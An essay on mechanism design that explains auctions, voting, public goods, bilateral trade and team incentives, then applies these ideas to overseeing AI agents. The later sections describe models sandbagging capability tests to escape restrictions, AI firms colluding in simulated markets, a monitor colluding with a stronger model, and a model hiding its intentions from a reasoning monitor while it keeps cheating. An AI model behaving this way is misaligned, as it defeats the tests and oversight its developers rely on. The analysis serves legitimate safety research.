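Suppose two bidders compete for an item in an auction where the winner pays his own bid. Each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Bidding the full value earns nothing, so both bid less. If the other bidder bids half his value, a bid of x wins with probability 2x, and a bidder with value v earns 2x(v − x) on average. This is greatest at x = v/2, so both bidding half their value is an equilibrium.

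The auctioneer could instead ask the bidders for their values and promise to enter half of each value as that bidder's bid. Honesty is then an equilibrium. If a bidder could gain by lying to the auctioneer, he could also have gained by bidding something other than half his value in the original auction, and we know he couldn't.

The same trick works for any mechanism. The designer asks the agents for their types, works out what each would have done in the original mechanism's equilibrium, and carries out the result. So if a mechanism achieves something in equilibrium, a mechanism in which agents report their types, and do best by reporting honestly, can achieve it too. This is called the *revelation principle*. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) website, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists independently extended it later in the decade.

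The principle makes impossibility proofs manageable: if no honest-report mechanism reaches an outcome, no other mechanism does either, so nobody has to examine every possible form of negotiation. It has limits as a practical guide, because the honest equilibrium may not be the only one and agents have to trust the designer to use their reports only as promised. Nisan adds that mechanisms with several rounds can save agents from describing all their preferences.

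### Voting without payments

Nine colleagues are choosing one of three projects, and the project with the most votes wins. Four want C, three want B, and two want A but prefer B to C. If everyone votes honestly, C wins with four votes. The two supporters of A do better by voting for B, which then wins five to four.

Other voting rules have the same weakness. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that any rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's favorite always wins. The theorem assumes that at least three options can win, that voters may rank them in any order, and that the rule uses neither payments nor chance.

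Nisan derives the theorem from an earlier one by Kenneth Arrow. He starts with a voting rule under which honest voting is a dominant strategy. To compare options a and b, he moves both to the top of every voter's list, keeps each voter's own order between them, and checks which one the rule selects. He shows that these comparisons produce a consistent ranking of all the options. In this ranking, a is above b if every voter prefers a to b, and the order of a and b depends only on how voters rank those two. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, the only way to get such a ranking is to always copy the same voter's.

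Majority votes between pairs of options fail because they can produce a cycle. If three voters rank the options abc, bca and cab, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. The proof of Arrow's theorem that Nisan gives starts with everyone preferring b to a, then switches the voters to preferring a one at a time. At some point one voter's switch reverses the group's ranking of a and b, and the proof shows that this voter must decide every other comparison too.

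With only two options, a majority vote makes honesty each voter's best strategy, whatever the others do. Restricting the possible preferences also helps. Suppose three people share a heated room, and each wants the temperature as close as possible to a personal ideal of 18, 21 or 22 degrees. If a manager averages their reports, they have a reason to exaggerate. Picking the middle report removes that reason. The person who wants 22 can't raise the temperature by claiming 26, and the person who wants 18 could change it only by claiming more than 21, which would make the room warmer.

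### A bridge for three villages

Payments offer another way around this problem, because they make agents pay for their claims about their preferences. Suppose a bridge would cost 12 and be worth 6, 5 and 4 to three villages. Its total value is 15, so building it yields a net gain of 3. Only the villages know their own values.

Suppose a government will build a bridge costing 12 only if the values that villages claim for it total at least 12, and it splits the cost in proportion to those claims. The true values total 15, and the first village's is 6, so it would pay 4.8 if every village told the truth. By claiming 4 instead, it could cut this to about 3.7. If all the villages understate their values, the claims may not reach 12, and the government won't build a bridge that everyone wants.

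The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which combines work by William Vickrey (1961), Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973), solves this problem. The government builds the bridge if the claims total more than 12. A village pays only if its claim changes the decision, and it then pays the part of the cost that the other villages' claims don't cover. The first village pays 12 − 9 = 3, the second pays 2 and the third pays 1.

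The other villages have claimed 9, so the first village can have the bridge for 3 by claiming more than 3. Its claim affects whether it buys at that price, but not the price. Since the bridge is worth 6 to it, it can't do better than tell the truth. If the bridge were worth only 2 to it, claiming more than 3 would mean paying 3 for something worth 2. The same reasoning holds whatever the other villages claim, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

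After paying, the villages are left with 6 − 3, 5 − 2 and 4 − 1, which is 3 each. This equals the bridge's entire net gain, so each village wants what is best for all of them together. But the villages' gains add up to 9, while the bridge's net gain is only 3. The government covers the difference of 6, because it collects only 6 toward the bridge's cost of 12.

More villages can make this worse. If a bridge costs 1,000 and a thousand villages each value it at 1.1, no single village's claim changes the decision, so the villages pay nothing and the government bears the whole cost. Nisan shows that no other mechanism can fix this while keeping honesty a dominant strategy, building the bridge exactly when it is worth the cost, and leaving no village worse off.

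Payments don't make every system goal achievable either. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that when there are three or more outcomes and agents may value them in any way, a rule can make honesty a dominant strategy only if it maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' values. The rule may also add a fixed bonus for particular outcomes or exclude some outcomes.

### Why the budget doesn't balance

The government could try to recover its money with extra charges, but to keep honesty dominant, it can only add a lump sum that doesn't depend on the village's own report. When the other villages have claimed 9, the first village must pay exactly 3 more if the bridge is built than if it isn't. If the difference were 3.5, a village that valued the bridge at 3.2 would understate its value and block a bridge worth building. If the difference were 2.5, a village that valued the bridge at 2.8 would exaggerate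 and get a bridge that costs more than it is worth.

In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the outcome with the highest total value, and have payments that always sum to zero. Their theorem assumes that agents measure their gains in money and that their possible values cover a continuous range.

Two agents are enough to see why. Suppose two neighbors are deciding whether to close their street to traffic, and each could gain or lose anything up to 1 from closing it. They should close it when their combined gain is positive. To make honesty dominant, the designer must leave each neighbor with the total gain minus a lump sum that depends only on the other's report. Call these lump sums A(v₂) for the first neighbor and B(v₁) for the second. Together the neighbors receive twice the total gain minus both lump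 sums. If no money enters or leaves, this must equal the total gain, so the lump sums must add up to the total gain. Four cases give

A(1) + B(1) = 2 (both gain 1, and the street closes)

A(−1) + B(−1) = 0 (both would lose 1, and it stays open)

A(1) + B(−1) = 0 (they disagree, and the total is 0)

A(−1) + B(1) = 0 (they disagree the other way).

The first two lines add up to 2 and the last two add up to 0, but both pairs contain the same four numbers, so no lump sums can satisfy all four lines.

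A designer who can bring in outside money or remove money from the system avoids the problem. Grassi uses payments of this kind in a scheme for AI agents and explicitly gives up budget balance. A designer can instead balance the budget by requiring only a Bayesian equilibrium, as Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979. In their mechanism, the other agents pay each agent the average effect of its report on them.

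If the neighbors' gains are equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a neighbor who reports r receives (1 − r²)/4 from the other. The street then closes with probability (1 + r)/2, so a neighbor whose true gain is v expects

v(1 + r)/2 + (1 − r²)/4,

minus a payment to the other neighbor that he can't influence. This is greatest at r = v, so honesty is best, and every payment by one neighbor goes to the other.

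The designer now has to know the probabilities and may also have to force people to take part. A neighbor who would lose 1 from the closure reports −1, which keeps the street open and earns him nothing. He still pays the other neighbor an average of 1/6, so he would rather stay out.

### Bargaining when either side can walk away

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked what is possible when nobody can force people to take part. One seller owns an item that one buyer might want, and each knows only their own value for it. The values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval. If the two intervals overlap, no mechanism can have all of these properties:

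- trade takes place whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does
- honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium
- neither trader, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part
- nobody outside subsidizes the trade.

Suppose both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain from trade would be 1/6. The proof compares this gain with what the traders must receive to report their values honestly.

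If a buyer gets the item with probability q, another buyer who values it slightly more, by d, could pretend to be him and end up better off than him by q × d. Honesty must leave the second buyer at least as well off as pretending would, so a buyer's expected payoff has to rise with his value at the rate q. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a buyer with value b gets the item whenever the seller's value is below b, which has probability b. His expected payoff must therefore be at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, the seller must also get at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6 on average, so someone else has to provide the difference.

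Without a subsidy, the designer has to give up some trades. If it allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least t, the traders trade less often and need smaller payoffs to report their values honestly. Their average payoffs must total at least (1 − t)³/3, while trade produces an average gain of (1 − t)²(1 + 2t)/6. The gain covers the payoffs only if t is at least 1/4. At t = 1/4 both equal 9/64, or 84% of the possible gain, and the rule blocks 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, the ones worth least. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no mechanism does better.

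A simple mechanism is enough to achieve this result. In a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied, the buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If the item is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade, though both would gain at a price of 0.6. They trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

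The table compares some other rules for the same example.

| Rule | When they trade | Average gain from trade | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy averaging 1/6 | Buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Buyer's value is above 1/2 and seller's is below | 1/8 | 75% |
| Seller makes a single offer | Buyer's value is at least halfway from the seller's to 1 | 1/8 | 75% |
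| Broker maximizes its profit | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

Under a fixed price, honesty is a dominant strategy for both traders. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that, for broad classes of rules, only fixed prices, possibly chosen at random, make honesty dominant while ensuring that neither trader ever regrets taking part and that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Relaxing the last condition can help. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a result that when the traders' values are correlated, a mechanism that withholds part of the buyer's payment can leave the traders with more than any fixed price would.

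The loss can be larger than in this example, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best mechanism without a subsidy always achieves at least half of the possible gain, however the two independent values are distributed. They also constructed cases where it achieves barely more than half. Earlier results had only placed the worst case between 32% and 74%.

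The theorem also requires that the values can fall anywhere in their intervals. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each equally likely. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and at a fixed price of 2 they trade in exactly that case.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites several proofs that the lost share of the gain shrinks toward zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, because each trader has less influence on the price. Similarly, the toll-setter on the two roads could refund the tolls without spoiling the incentive because no single driver could affect the refund. The villages' problem, by contrast, gets worse as the number of villages grows, because they all share one bridge and a village that pays nothing can still use it.

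### Teams whose members hide their effort

A designer may know everyone's preferences and still be unable to see what they do. Rauba and colleagues distinguish this problem, called hidden action, from hidden information about an agent's type in systems of AI agents. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that hidden action creates a budget problem much like the villages'.

Suppose two partners choose efforts e₁ and e₂, their output is e₁ + e₂, and effort e costs a partner e²/2. Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, so each partner should work until the marginal cost of effort, which is e, reaches 1. Output is then 2, the efforts cost 1/2 each, and the surplus is 1.

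If the partners split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each stops at e = 1/2. Output falls to 1, the efforts cost 1/8 each, and the surplus is 3/4. Unequal shares produce a smaller surplus. If one partner gets everything, the other does no work, and the surplus is 1/2.

No other way of dividing the output solves the problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains the proof with an example. Suppose one partner cuts effort from 1 to 0.9, which saves that partner 0.095 and lowers output by 0.1. To deter this, that partner's pay has to fall by at least 0.095. But the designer sees only the output and can't tell which partner slacked, so it has to cut both partners' pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total. If the partners always divide exactly what they produce, their total pay can fall by only 0.1, the amount of lost output.

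The theorem covers any team of two or more members who care only about money and effort. It assumes that output and the cost of effort change smoothly, that every member should do some work, and that the team always divides all of its output among its members.

An outsider can restore the full surplus by taking all the output, x, and paying each partner x − 1. Each partner then receives the whole benefit of any extra effort and chooses e = 1, whatever the other does. Output is 2, the partners get 1 each, and the outsider breaks even. If output falls to 1.9, the partners get 0.9 each and the outsider keeps the remaining 0.1.

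This means the outsider gains when a partner slacks. A partner who cuts effort to 0.9 loses only 0.005 overall, because the effort saved nearly makes up for the lower pay. An outsider who gains 0.1 from the cut could secretly pay that partner 0.05 to make it, leaving both of them better off and the other partner 0.1 worse off.

Border describes a scheme in which the outsider pays nothing in. For example, each partner could get 1 if output reached 2 and nothing otherwise. A partner who expects the other to work would work too, but one who expects the other to do nothing would have to produce 2 alone, at a cost of 2, to earn 1. Both partners doing nothing is therefore also an equilibrium, so the scheme achieves only partial implementation. It also requires the partners to give up everything they have made if they fall just short. The notes *Holmstrom (1999)* point out that they would want to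 renegotiate.

Better measurement is another solution. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition for when a team can do its best work and still share out all its output. If the team's n members choose k efforts in total and the designer measures output along m separate dimensions, the team can almost always do both when m is greater than k/(n − 1), and almost never otherwise. With one effort each, a team of two needs three measurements, but a team of ten needs only two. Extra measurements help the designer identify members who can't have caused a shortfall, so that it can fine the others and give the money to those members.

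Rasmusen (1987) showed that Holmström's result also doesn't generally hold for people who dislike risk. If output falls short, a "massacre" contract fines every member except one chosen at random, who collects the fines. All the money stays in the team, but because the members dislike risk, the gamble leaves them worse off than the missing output alone would.

### Two bidders against the mechanism

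The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism protects the designer against one liar at a time, but two villages that cooperate can easily defeat it. If the first two villages each claim that the bridge is worth 12, neither claim alone changes the decision, so neither village pays anything.

In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two radio licenses in which collusion also gives the licenses to bidders who value them less. The first bidder would pay up to $2 billion for the pair but has no use for one license alone. Two smaller bidders each want one license and value it at $0.5 billion. If everyone bids honestly, the first bidder wins both licenses and pays $1 billion, the total value the other two lose by not winning.

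Now suppose each small bidder claims that a license is worth $2 billion. The mechanism gives each of them one. The second bidder's price is the reported value the others could get without that bidder, minus the reported value they get now. Both amounts are $2 billion, because the third bidder claims to value a license that much, so the second bidder pays nothing. The same holds for the third bidder. The colluders get licenses worth $1 billion to them for free, although the licenses would have been worth $2 billion to the first bidder.

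Neither colluder would gain by returning to an honest bid, so the agreement doesn't need enforcement. But each must trust the other to exaggerate too. If only one does, the small bidders still win, and the exaggerator pays $1.5 billion for a license worth $0.5 billion.

A single bidder can run the same scheme by entering under two names. Ausubel and Milgrom show that such schemes fail when every bidder regards the licenses as substitutes. If the first bidder valued each license at $1 billion, each colluder would have to pay $1 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom also note that the mechanism can raise nothing even when everyone is honest, a weakness they consider decisive for most practical uses. If the small bidders actually valued a license at $2 billion each, they would still pay zero.

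Collusion is a problem even when only one item is for sale. Suppose three bidders value it at 10, 8 and 3, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the top two agree that only one will bid, the price falls from 8 to 3. Graham and Marshall (1987) point out that such a ring gains nothing unless it includes the two bidders with the highest values.

*Bidder collusion* (2006) finds that a ring that can't control its members' bids can suppress all competition among them in this kind of auction, but not when winners pay their own bids. Here the chosen winner can safely bid 10, because a partner who cheated and outbid him would pay 10 for an item he values at 8. If winners pay their own bids, the chosen winner wants to bid just over 3, and the partner can easily outbid him. Without collusion, both auctions raise the same amount on average in the example with two bidders whose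 values lie between 0 and 1. A designer who fears collusion may therefore prefer the auction in which winners pay their own bids, even though bidders then bid less than the item is worth to them.

The seller can cheat too, by entering a false bid just below the highest one. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) cites an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are shills, who bid on the seller's behalf. It also notes that auction theory has mostly left collusion and cheating by sellers to enforcement outside the auction.

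### What a more intelligent designer could overcome

All four impossibility theorems hold even if the designer has unlimited computing power, because the designer still would not know what the bridge was worth to each village or which partner had slacked.

A designer with more information could do better. In the bargaining example, suppose that the designer and both traders could observe whether each value was above or below 1/2. If the seller's was below and the buyer's above, a fixed price of 1/2 would capture the entire gain. If both were in the same half, the traders would face a smaller version of the original problem. Across all cases, the best mechanism would achieve at least 96% of the possible gain, up from 84%. A more intelligent designer could therefore do better by inferring people's values more accurately from what it could observe, but not simply by finding cleverer rules.

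Other obstacles come from computation. To run the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the designer has to find the outcome with the highest total value, and Duke University's *Mechanism design* notes that this is sometimes too hard. With 20 different licenses, a bidder might have to value more than a million packages, and finding the best way to divide the licenses is NP-complete in general.

Approximating the best outcome can give agents a reason to misreport their preferences. Each agent receives the total value of the chosen outcome, minus a lump sum, so if the designer's method misses the best outcome, an agent may gain by reporting false values that lead it to a better one. Nisan describes a solution for cases where each bidder's preferences reduce to a single number, the value of winning. The designer can then use any method in which raising a bid never turns a win into a loss, provided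 each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. For richer preferences, better algorithms and faster computers would bring the designer closer to the exact mechanism.

Computation is less of an obstacle in bargaining. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (2021) describes the best mechanism as practically impossible to use for most probability distributions, because its formula contains integrals that are hard to solve. But Liu and colleagues show that if values can take only finitely many levels, the best mechanism is the solution to a linear program, which a computer can solve. Their results also show that a fine enough grid of levels loses little of the possible gain.

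The revelation principle assumes that agents play an equilibrium. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, shows that the principle fails for agents that reason only a few steps ahead about what others will do, since they may behave differently when the designer replaces a game with a direct request to report their preferences honestly. More sophisticated agents would fit the theory better, so its impossibility results are more relevant to them.

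Voters' limited ability to calculate may protect the designer from manipulation. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began studying how hard it is to work out a profitable lie in an election. If only this difficulty keeps voters honest, those who reason better will be more likely to lie.

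## Incentives for AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown

The three villages could hide what the bridge was worth to them, but the government knew what they could do. The developer of an AI agent may not know what the agent will pursue or what it can do, because both emerge from training. Bergemann and colleagues extend mechanism design to this case.

In the model, an agent's type includes its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs about the world and the quality of the information it will receive. The agent first reports its type, and the mechanism recommends a plan and attaches a reward to each action. The agent then learns something about its situation and acts. A "report" can be anything the designer observes before deciding how to treat the agent, such as a test score or a record of past behavior.

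Agents can hide abilities they have but generally can't fake ones they lack. For example, a model that can find security flaws can deliberately fail a test of that skill. A model without the skill usually can't pass, though it might if it has memorized the answers. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*, and Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did it after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Training can produce similar behavior without any plan, if it removes models that misbehave visibly and keeps those that misbehave only when unobserved.

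An auctioneer needs only honest bids, because the auctioneer hands over the item. An AI agent carries out its own actions, so the designer needs it to be honest about its type and to obey the plan it is given. The designer must also deter the agent from combining the two kinds of cheating by misreporting its type and then ignoring the plan for the type it reported.

### When rewards can secure honesty and obedience

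The condition for obedience is that no type of agent can raise the total of its own payoffs by swapping actions among signals. This is the test described earlier for an agent that sees a signal and then goes up or down, applied here to every type.

The condition for honesty applies the same idea to types. Let Gₛ(t) be the average payoff that type s would get from the rewards meant for type t if it always took its own best available action. If types 1 and 2 can each pass for the other, honesty requires

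G₁(1) + G₂(2) ≥ G₁(2) + G₂(1).

A bonus for reporting a particular type appears once on each side and cancels, so adding bonuses can't make a failing plan pass this test. The plan must also pass the test for every longer cycle of types in which each can imitate the next. The designer can implement a plan with rewards that depend only on the report and the action if and only if some such rewards meet both conditions.

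If type 1 can pass for type 2 but type 2 can't pass for type 1, there is no cycle to check. The designer can pay type 1 a bonus for revealing its ability, and type 2 can't claim it.

### A purchasing agent that hides its ability

In Bergemann and colleagues' main example, the designer can't pay bonuses and can only limit what the agent does. Suppose an AI buys supplies. The right amount to spend each day is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the AI knows it. The designer's loss is the square of the error, so spending $10 too much gives a loss of 100. The AI is equally likely to be a weaker model that can't handle orders above $80 or a stronger one that can handle any order. The designer sets a spending cap based on a test that only the stronger model can pass.

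Suppose first that the more capable model wants to spend the right amount, while the weaker one wants to spend $50 too much. A designer that knew which model it had would leave the more capable one free and cap the weaker one at $50. The test achieves the same result, because the more capable model passes to avoid a cap, while the weaker one would like to escape its cap but can't pass.

If the biases are swapped, the abler model is the one biased toward overspending. A fully informed designer would cap it at $50 and the weaker model at $80, which is high enough not to restrict the weaker model. But if the designer assigns those caps by test score, the abler model will deliberately fail the test to get the $80 cap.

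| Rule | Loss with weaker model | Loss with abler model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cap for each model, with full knowledge | 27 | 833 | 430 |
| Same caps, assigned by test score | 27 | 1,193 | 610 |
| One cap of $65 for both | 143 | 935 | 539 |

Here, trusting the test is worse than having no test. To prevent sandbagging, the cap must never fall as the score rises. The designer wants it to fall, so the best it can do is set the same cap for both models. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If bias rises with ability, testing is no better than a single cap. If bias falls as ability rises, testing works as well as knowing the AI's type. If models of middling ability are the most biased, the designer should set the same cap for a range of them and loosen it only for models that prove they are much more able.

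Bergemann and colleagues quote the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which require stronger safeguards as a model's measured abilities rise. To the extent that those safeguards restrict what the model can do, the policies resemble the falling cap and give a model that values its freedom a reason to score badly.

Testing is useless in the second case only because the designer can't pay or charge the model. If it could, it would charge the abler model 100, in units of the model's own squared error, for each extra dollar spent. The model would then spend exactly the right amount. A bonus of about 6,400 for passing the test would make the model accept that charge instead of hiding its ability.

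If both models could handle any order, no test could tell them apart. With biases of $0 and $50, the best single cap is again about $65, and Bergemann and colleagues show that no menu of permissions does better. The cap is $100 minus the square root of the average squared bias, so uncertainty about the bias lowers the cap as much as bias itself does. The researchers treat interpretability research as a way to narrow the range of biases the designer considers possible, and find that it is worth more when the AI is better aligned, since a better-aligned AI gets more freedom. But narrowing the range isn't always useful. Suppose the average bias is $31 and the AI is equally likely to be above or below it by some fixed amount. Once that amount exceeds about $22, a slightly wider gap helps the designer, because the cap restrains the more biased model while the less biased one uses its freedom well.

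### Scoring agents against one another

A designer with several agents can use what each one knows about the others. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that when bidders' values are correlated, a seller can usually earn as much as if it knew every value. The seller adds a side bet on what the other bidders will report. A bidder's own value affects what he expects the others to report, so bidders with different values prefer different bets, and each bidder's choice reveals his value. The impossibility theorem for bargaining does not rule this out, because it applies to traders whose values are independent.

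Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents. Suppose two AIs inspect a machine that is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, both see a green light. If it is faulty, one AI, chosen at random, sees red and the other sees green. The designer wants both AIs to approve a safe machine and reject a faulty one, but each AI prefers to approve. The designer asks each AI what it saw and scores its report against the other's.

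| An AI's report | Score if the other reports green | Score if the other reports red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 7 | 1 |
| Red | 9 | −9 |

An AI that saw green thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too, so it expects a score of 5 from reporting green and 3 from reporting red. An AI that saw red knows that the other saw green, so it gets 9 for reporting red and 7 for reporting green. Honesty earns 2 more in both cases. The designer then offsets the AIs' preference for approval with an equal charge and forbids any decision that doesn't fit the reports. The scores are therefore used only to learn what the AIs saw, and the designer controls the decision directly.

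The method works for any plan the agents can carry out, provided that different types hold different beliefs about the other agents and the designer knows those beliefs. The rewards must be large when beliefs are similar, because halving the distance between two types' beliefs quadruples the scores needed to separate them.

Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If the first AI always reports red and the second always reports green, neither gains by changing its report. The first would get 7 instead of 9, and the second would get −9 instead of 1. The designer learns nothing, and the AIs reject every machine. If the AIs could bind themselves to an agreement, both would always report green. Each would get 7 instead of the average of 6 from honest reporting, and they would approve every faulty machine. Each would be tempted to break the agreement by reporting red, but two copies of the same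 model might trust each other not to.

Bergemann and colleagues cite an experiment by Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen that used a related scoring method on language models, though it concerned truthful answers rather than actions. Training on the scores recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost when the researchers trained them to deceive. The method worked better when the models were larger relative to the model that helped score them.

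### Rewards that depend on another agent's action

A designer can also use competition. Suppose two purchasing AIs should spend the same amount, but one is biased toward overspending and the other is equally biased toward underspending. The designer knows the biases are opposite, but not how large they are or which AI has which. The designer fines each AI 4.5 times the square of the difference between their spending.

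If the biases are $10 each way, the AIs end up $1 above and $1 below the right amount. Each moves toward the other to reduce its fine, and the right amount lies halfway between them. Larger fines bring them closer. This equilibrium is unique. Collusion would help the designer, since AIs that counted each other's fines as their own would each miss by about $0.53 instead of $1.

The result depends on how the biases are related. If both AIs want to overspend by $10, they agree with each other, never pay a fine and keep overspending. This is the more likely situation for two copies of one model. Bergemann and colleagues give a general method that works for any known relationship in which one agent's bias falls as the other's rises and an unbiased agent always has an unbiased partner. They leave open how to design these rewards when no such relationship exists.

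### A weak monitor with a bias of its own

Developers increasingly use a weaker, more trusted model to oversee a stronger one. Suppose a strong purchasing AI is biased toward overspending by $30. The monitor can't work out the right amount to spend, but it can detect the strong AI's bias, for instance by reading its reasoning. The monitor is also biased, toward overspending by $10.

If the monitor can only approve the strong AI or replace it with a fixed payment of $50, it approves the AI, which then overspends by $30. If the monitor can set any rewards, it cancels $20 of the bias and leaves the $10 that suits the monitor. Giving the monitor more power helps the designer here, but it would do harm if the strong AI had no bias, because the monitor would then introduce its own.

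Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can do better by choosing the menu of rewards the monitor picks from. For every bias the monitor might report, the menu contains a schedule of charges that exactly cancels it, so an honest report of $30 makes the strong AI spend the right amount. To stop the monitor from reporting $20 instead, every schedule also permits two absurd actions, such as spending $180 or returning $80. The designer prices these so that the strong AI takes one only if its remaining bias makes it want to spend more than $100 or less than nothing.

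If the monitor reports $20, the strong AI still has a bias of $10. On days when the right amount is above $90, the AI wants to spend more than $100, so it spends $180. The monitor's average loss is 100 if it reports honestly and about 563 if it reports $20. The designer can reach the first-best outcome without knowing the monitor's bias, as long as the designer knows an upper limit on that bias. If the limit is $10, the high amount must be more than about $156.

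The same threat increases the loss from honest mistakes. If the monitor mistakenly reports the strong AI's bias as $25, the strong AI spends $180 on one day in twenty, and the designer's average loss is about 364. A monitor that made the same mistake but could set rewards freely would leave $15 of overspending, for a loss of 225. Collusion would also defeat the scheme. The monitor could agree to report $20 if the strong AI promised never to spend more than $100, and both would be better off than under an honest report.

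### What the theory takes for granted

Several of these results use rewards of unlimited size, including infinite penalties for forbidden actions. During training, a reward is only a number, so the designer can make it as large as they like. After deployment, the designer may have little to offer except permissions, and an infinite penalty works only if the designer can block the action.

The designer must also keep its promises. A more capable model that passes a test to gain more freedom will stop passing if it expects the developer to restrict it once the developer knows what it can do. The model is in the same position as the builders in the flood plain example. The theory is static and treats an agent's entire course of action as a single choice. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a designer might revise its rules after seeing what agents do, but leave that problem for later work.

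The assumption of fixed preferences is harder to defend. A bonus doesn't change a courier's tastes, but a training reward works by changing the model, so it can alter the preferences it was meant to reveal. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. They suggest treating their results as conditional on a model's instructions, because measured preferences can change with the prompt.

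The theory's focus on partial implementation matters little with a single agent, but with several agents it does not rule out the case of the inspectors who always give the same reports.

### Sanctions in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforced rules can stop AI agents from colluding. They propose making groups of agents safe through public rules with real consequences, instead of relying on each agent's values, an approach they also call Institutional AI. Under this approach, a designer only has to assume that agents respond to gains and losses.

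The experiment uses a market in which two AI-run firms repeatedly decide how much of two products to make, and the price of each product falls as total output rises. It builds on earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price was $100 minus half the total quantity, and each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If the firms compete, each earns about $1,444 a round. If they collude, with each making only its cheaper product and leaving the other to its rival, each can earn $1,800, and customers pay $70 a unit instead of about $63. Lin's agents divided the market this way without exchanging messages.

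Sanctions deter collusion if

p × S ≥ gain from colluding,

where p is the chance that the rules catch a firm and S is the size of the sanction. With these numbers, the gain is about $356 a round.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs. In the first condition, the firms maximized profit. In the second, their prompts also prohibited collusion. In the third, a program monitored each firm's output for signs of market division. It issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms were notified of their status each round and could return to good standing.

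| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. The prohibition made no reliable difference. Under it, pairs running Grok-4 Fast colluded less, but pairs running GPT-5 Mini colluded more. Written instructions had a greater effect on Yadav and colleagues' agents, which lost nothing by following them.

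The program punished at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in all, so the threat of sanctions alone did not make the firms behave well. The comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which reminded firms of the rules every round and told them how to recover.

Another weakness is that the researchers graded collusion by only two signs, firms specializing in one product and one firm dominating a product. The program also watched for firms that changed their output together or kept it nearly equal for several rounds, but neither pattern counted toward the grade. Firms that each made some of both products while jointly keeping total output low could therefore have received a good grade, even if the program had fined them. Total profit fell by 16%, but the drop reflects fines as well as competition, so it doesn't show how much customers gained.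 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

This was also an easier problem than the one Bergemann and colleagues pose. The researchers had told the agents to maximize profit, so they knew the agents' goal and could calculate a fine large enough to affect their behavior.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies sanctions during training. A solver model answers questions and can gain from persuasive wrong answers. An auditor model can check the answers at a cost.

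Suppose the solver gains 1 from every wrong answer but loses 4 if the auditor checks it. The auditor loses 1 for each check and gains 10 for each wrong answer it finds. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 25% of answers, which leaves the solver indifferent between honesty and bluffing. The solver gives wrong answers 10% of the time, which leaves the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking.

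Doubling the solver's penalty to 8 halves the number of checks, because the auditor needs to check only 12.5% of answers to keep the solver indifferent, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers. Doubling the auditor's reward for finding errors halves the number of wrong answers. A designer who considers only the solver's incentives can therefore weaken oversight without improving behavior.

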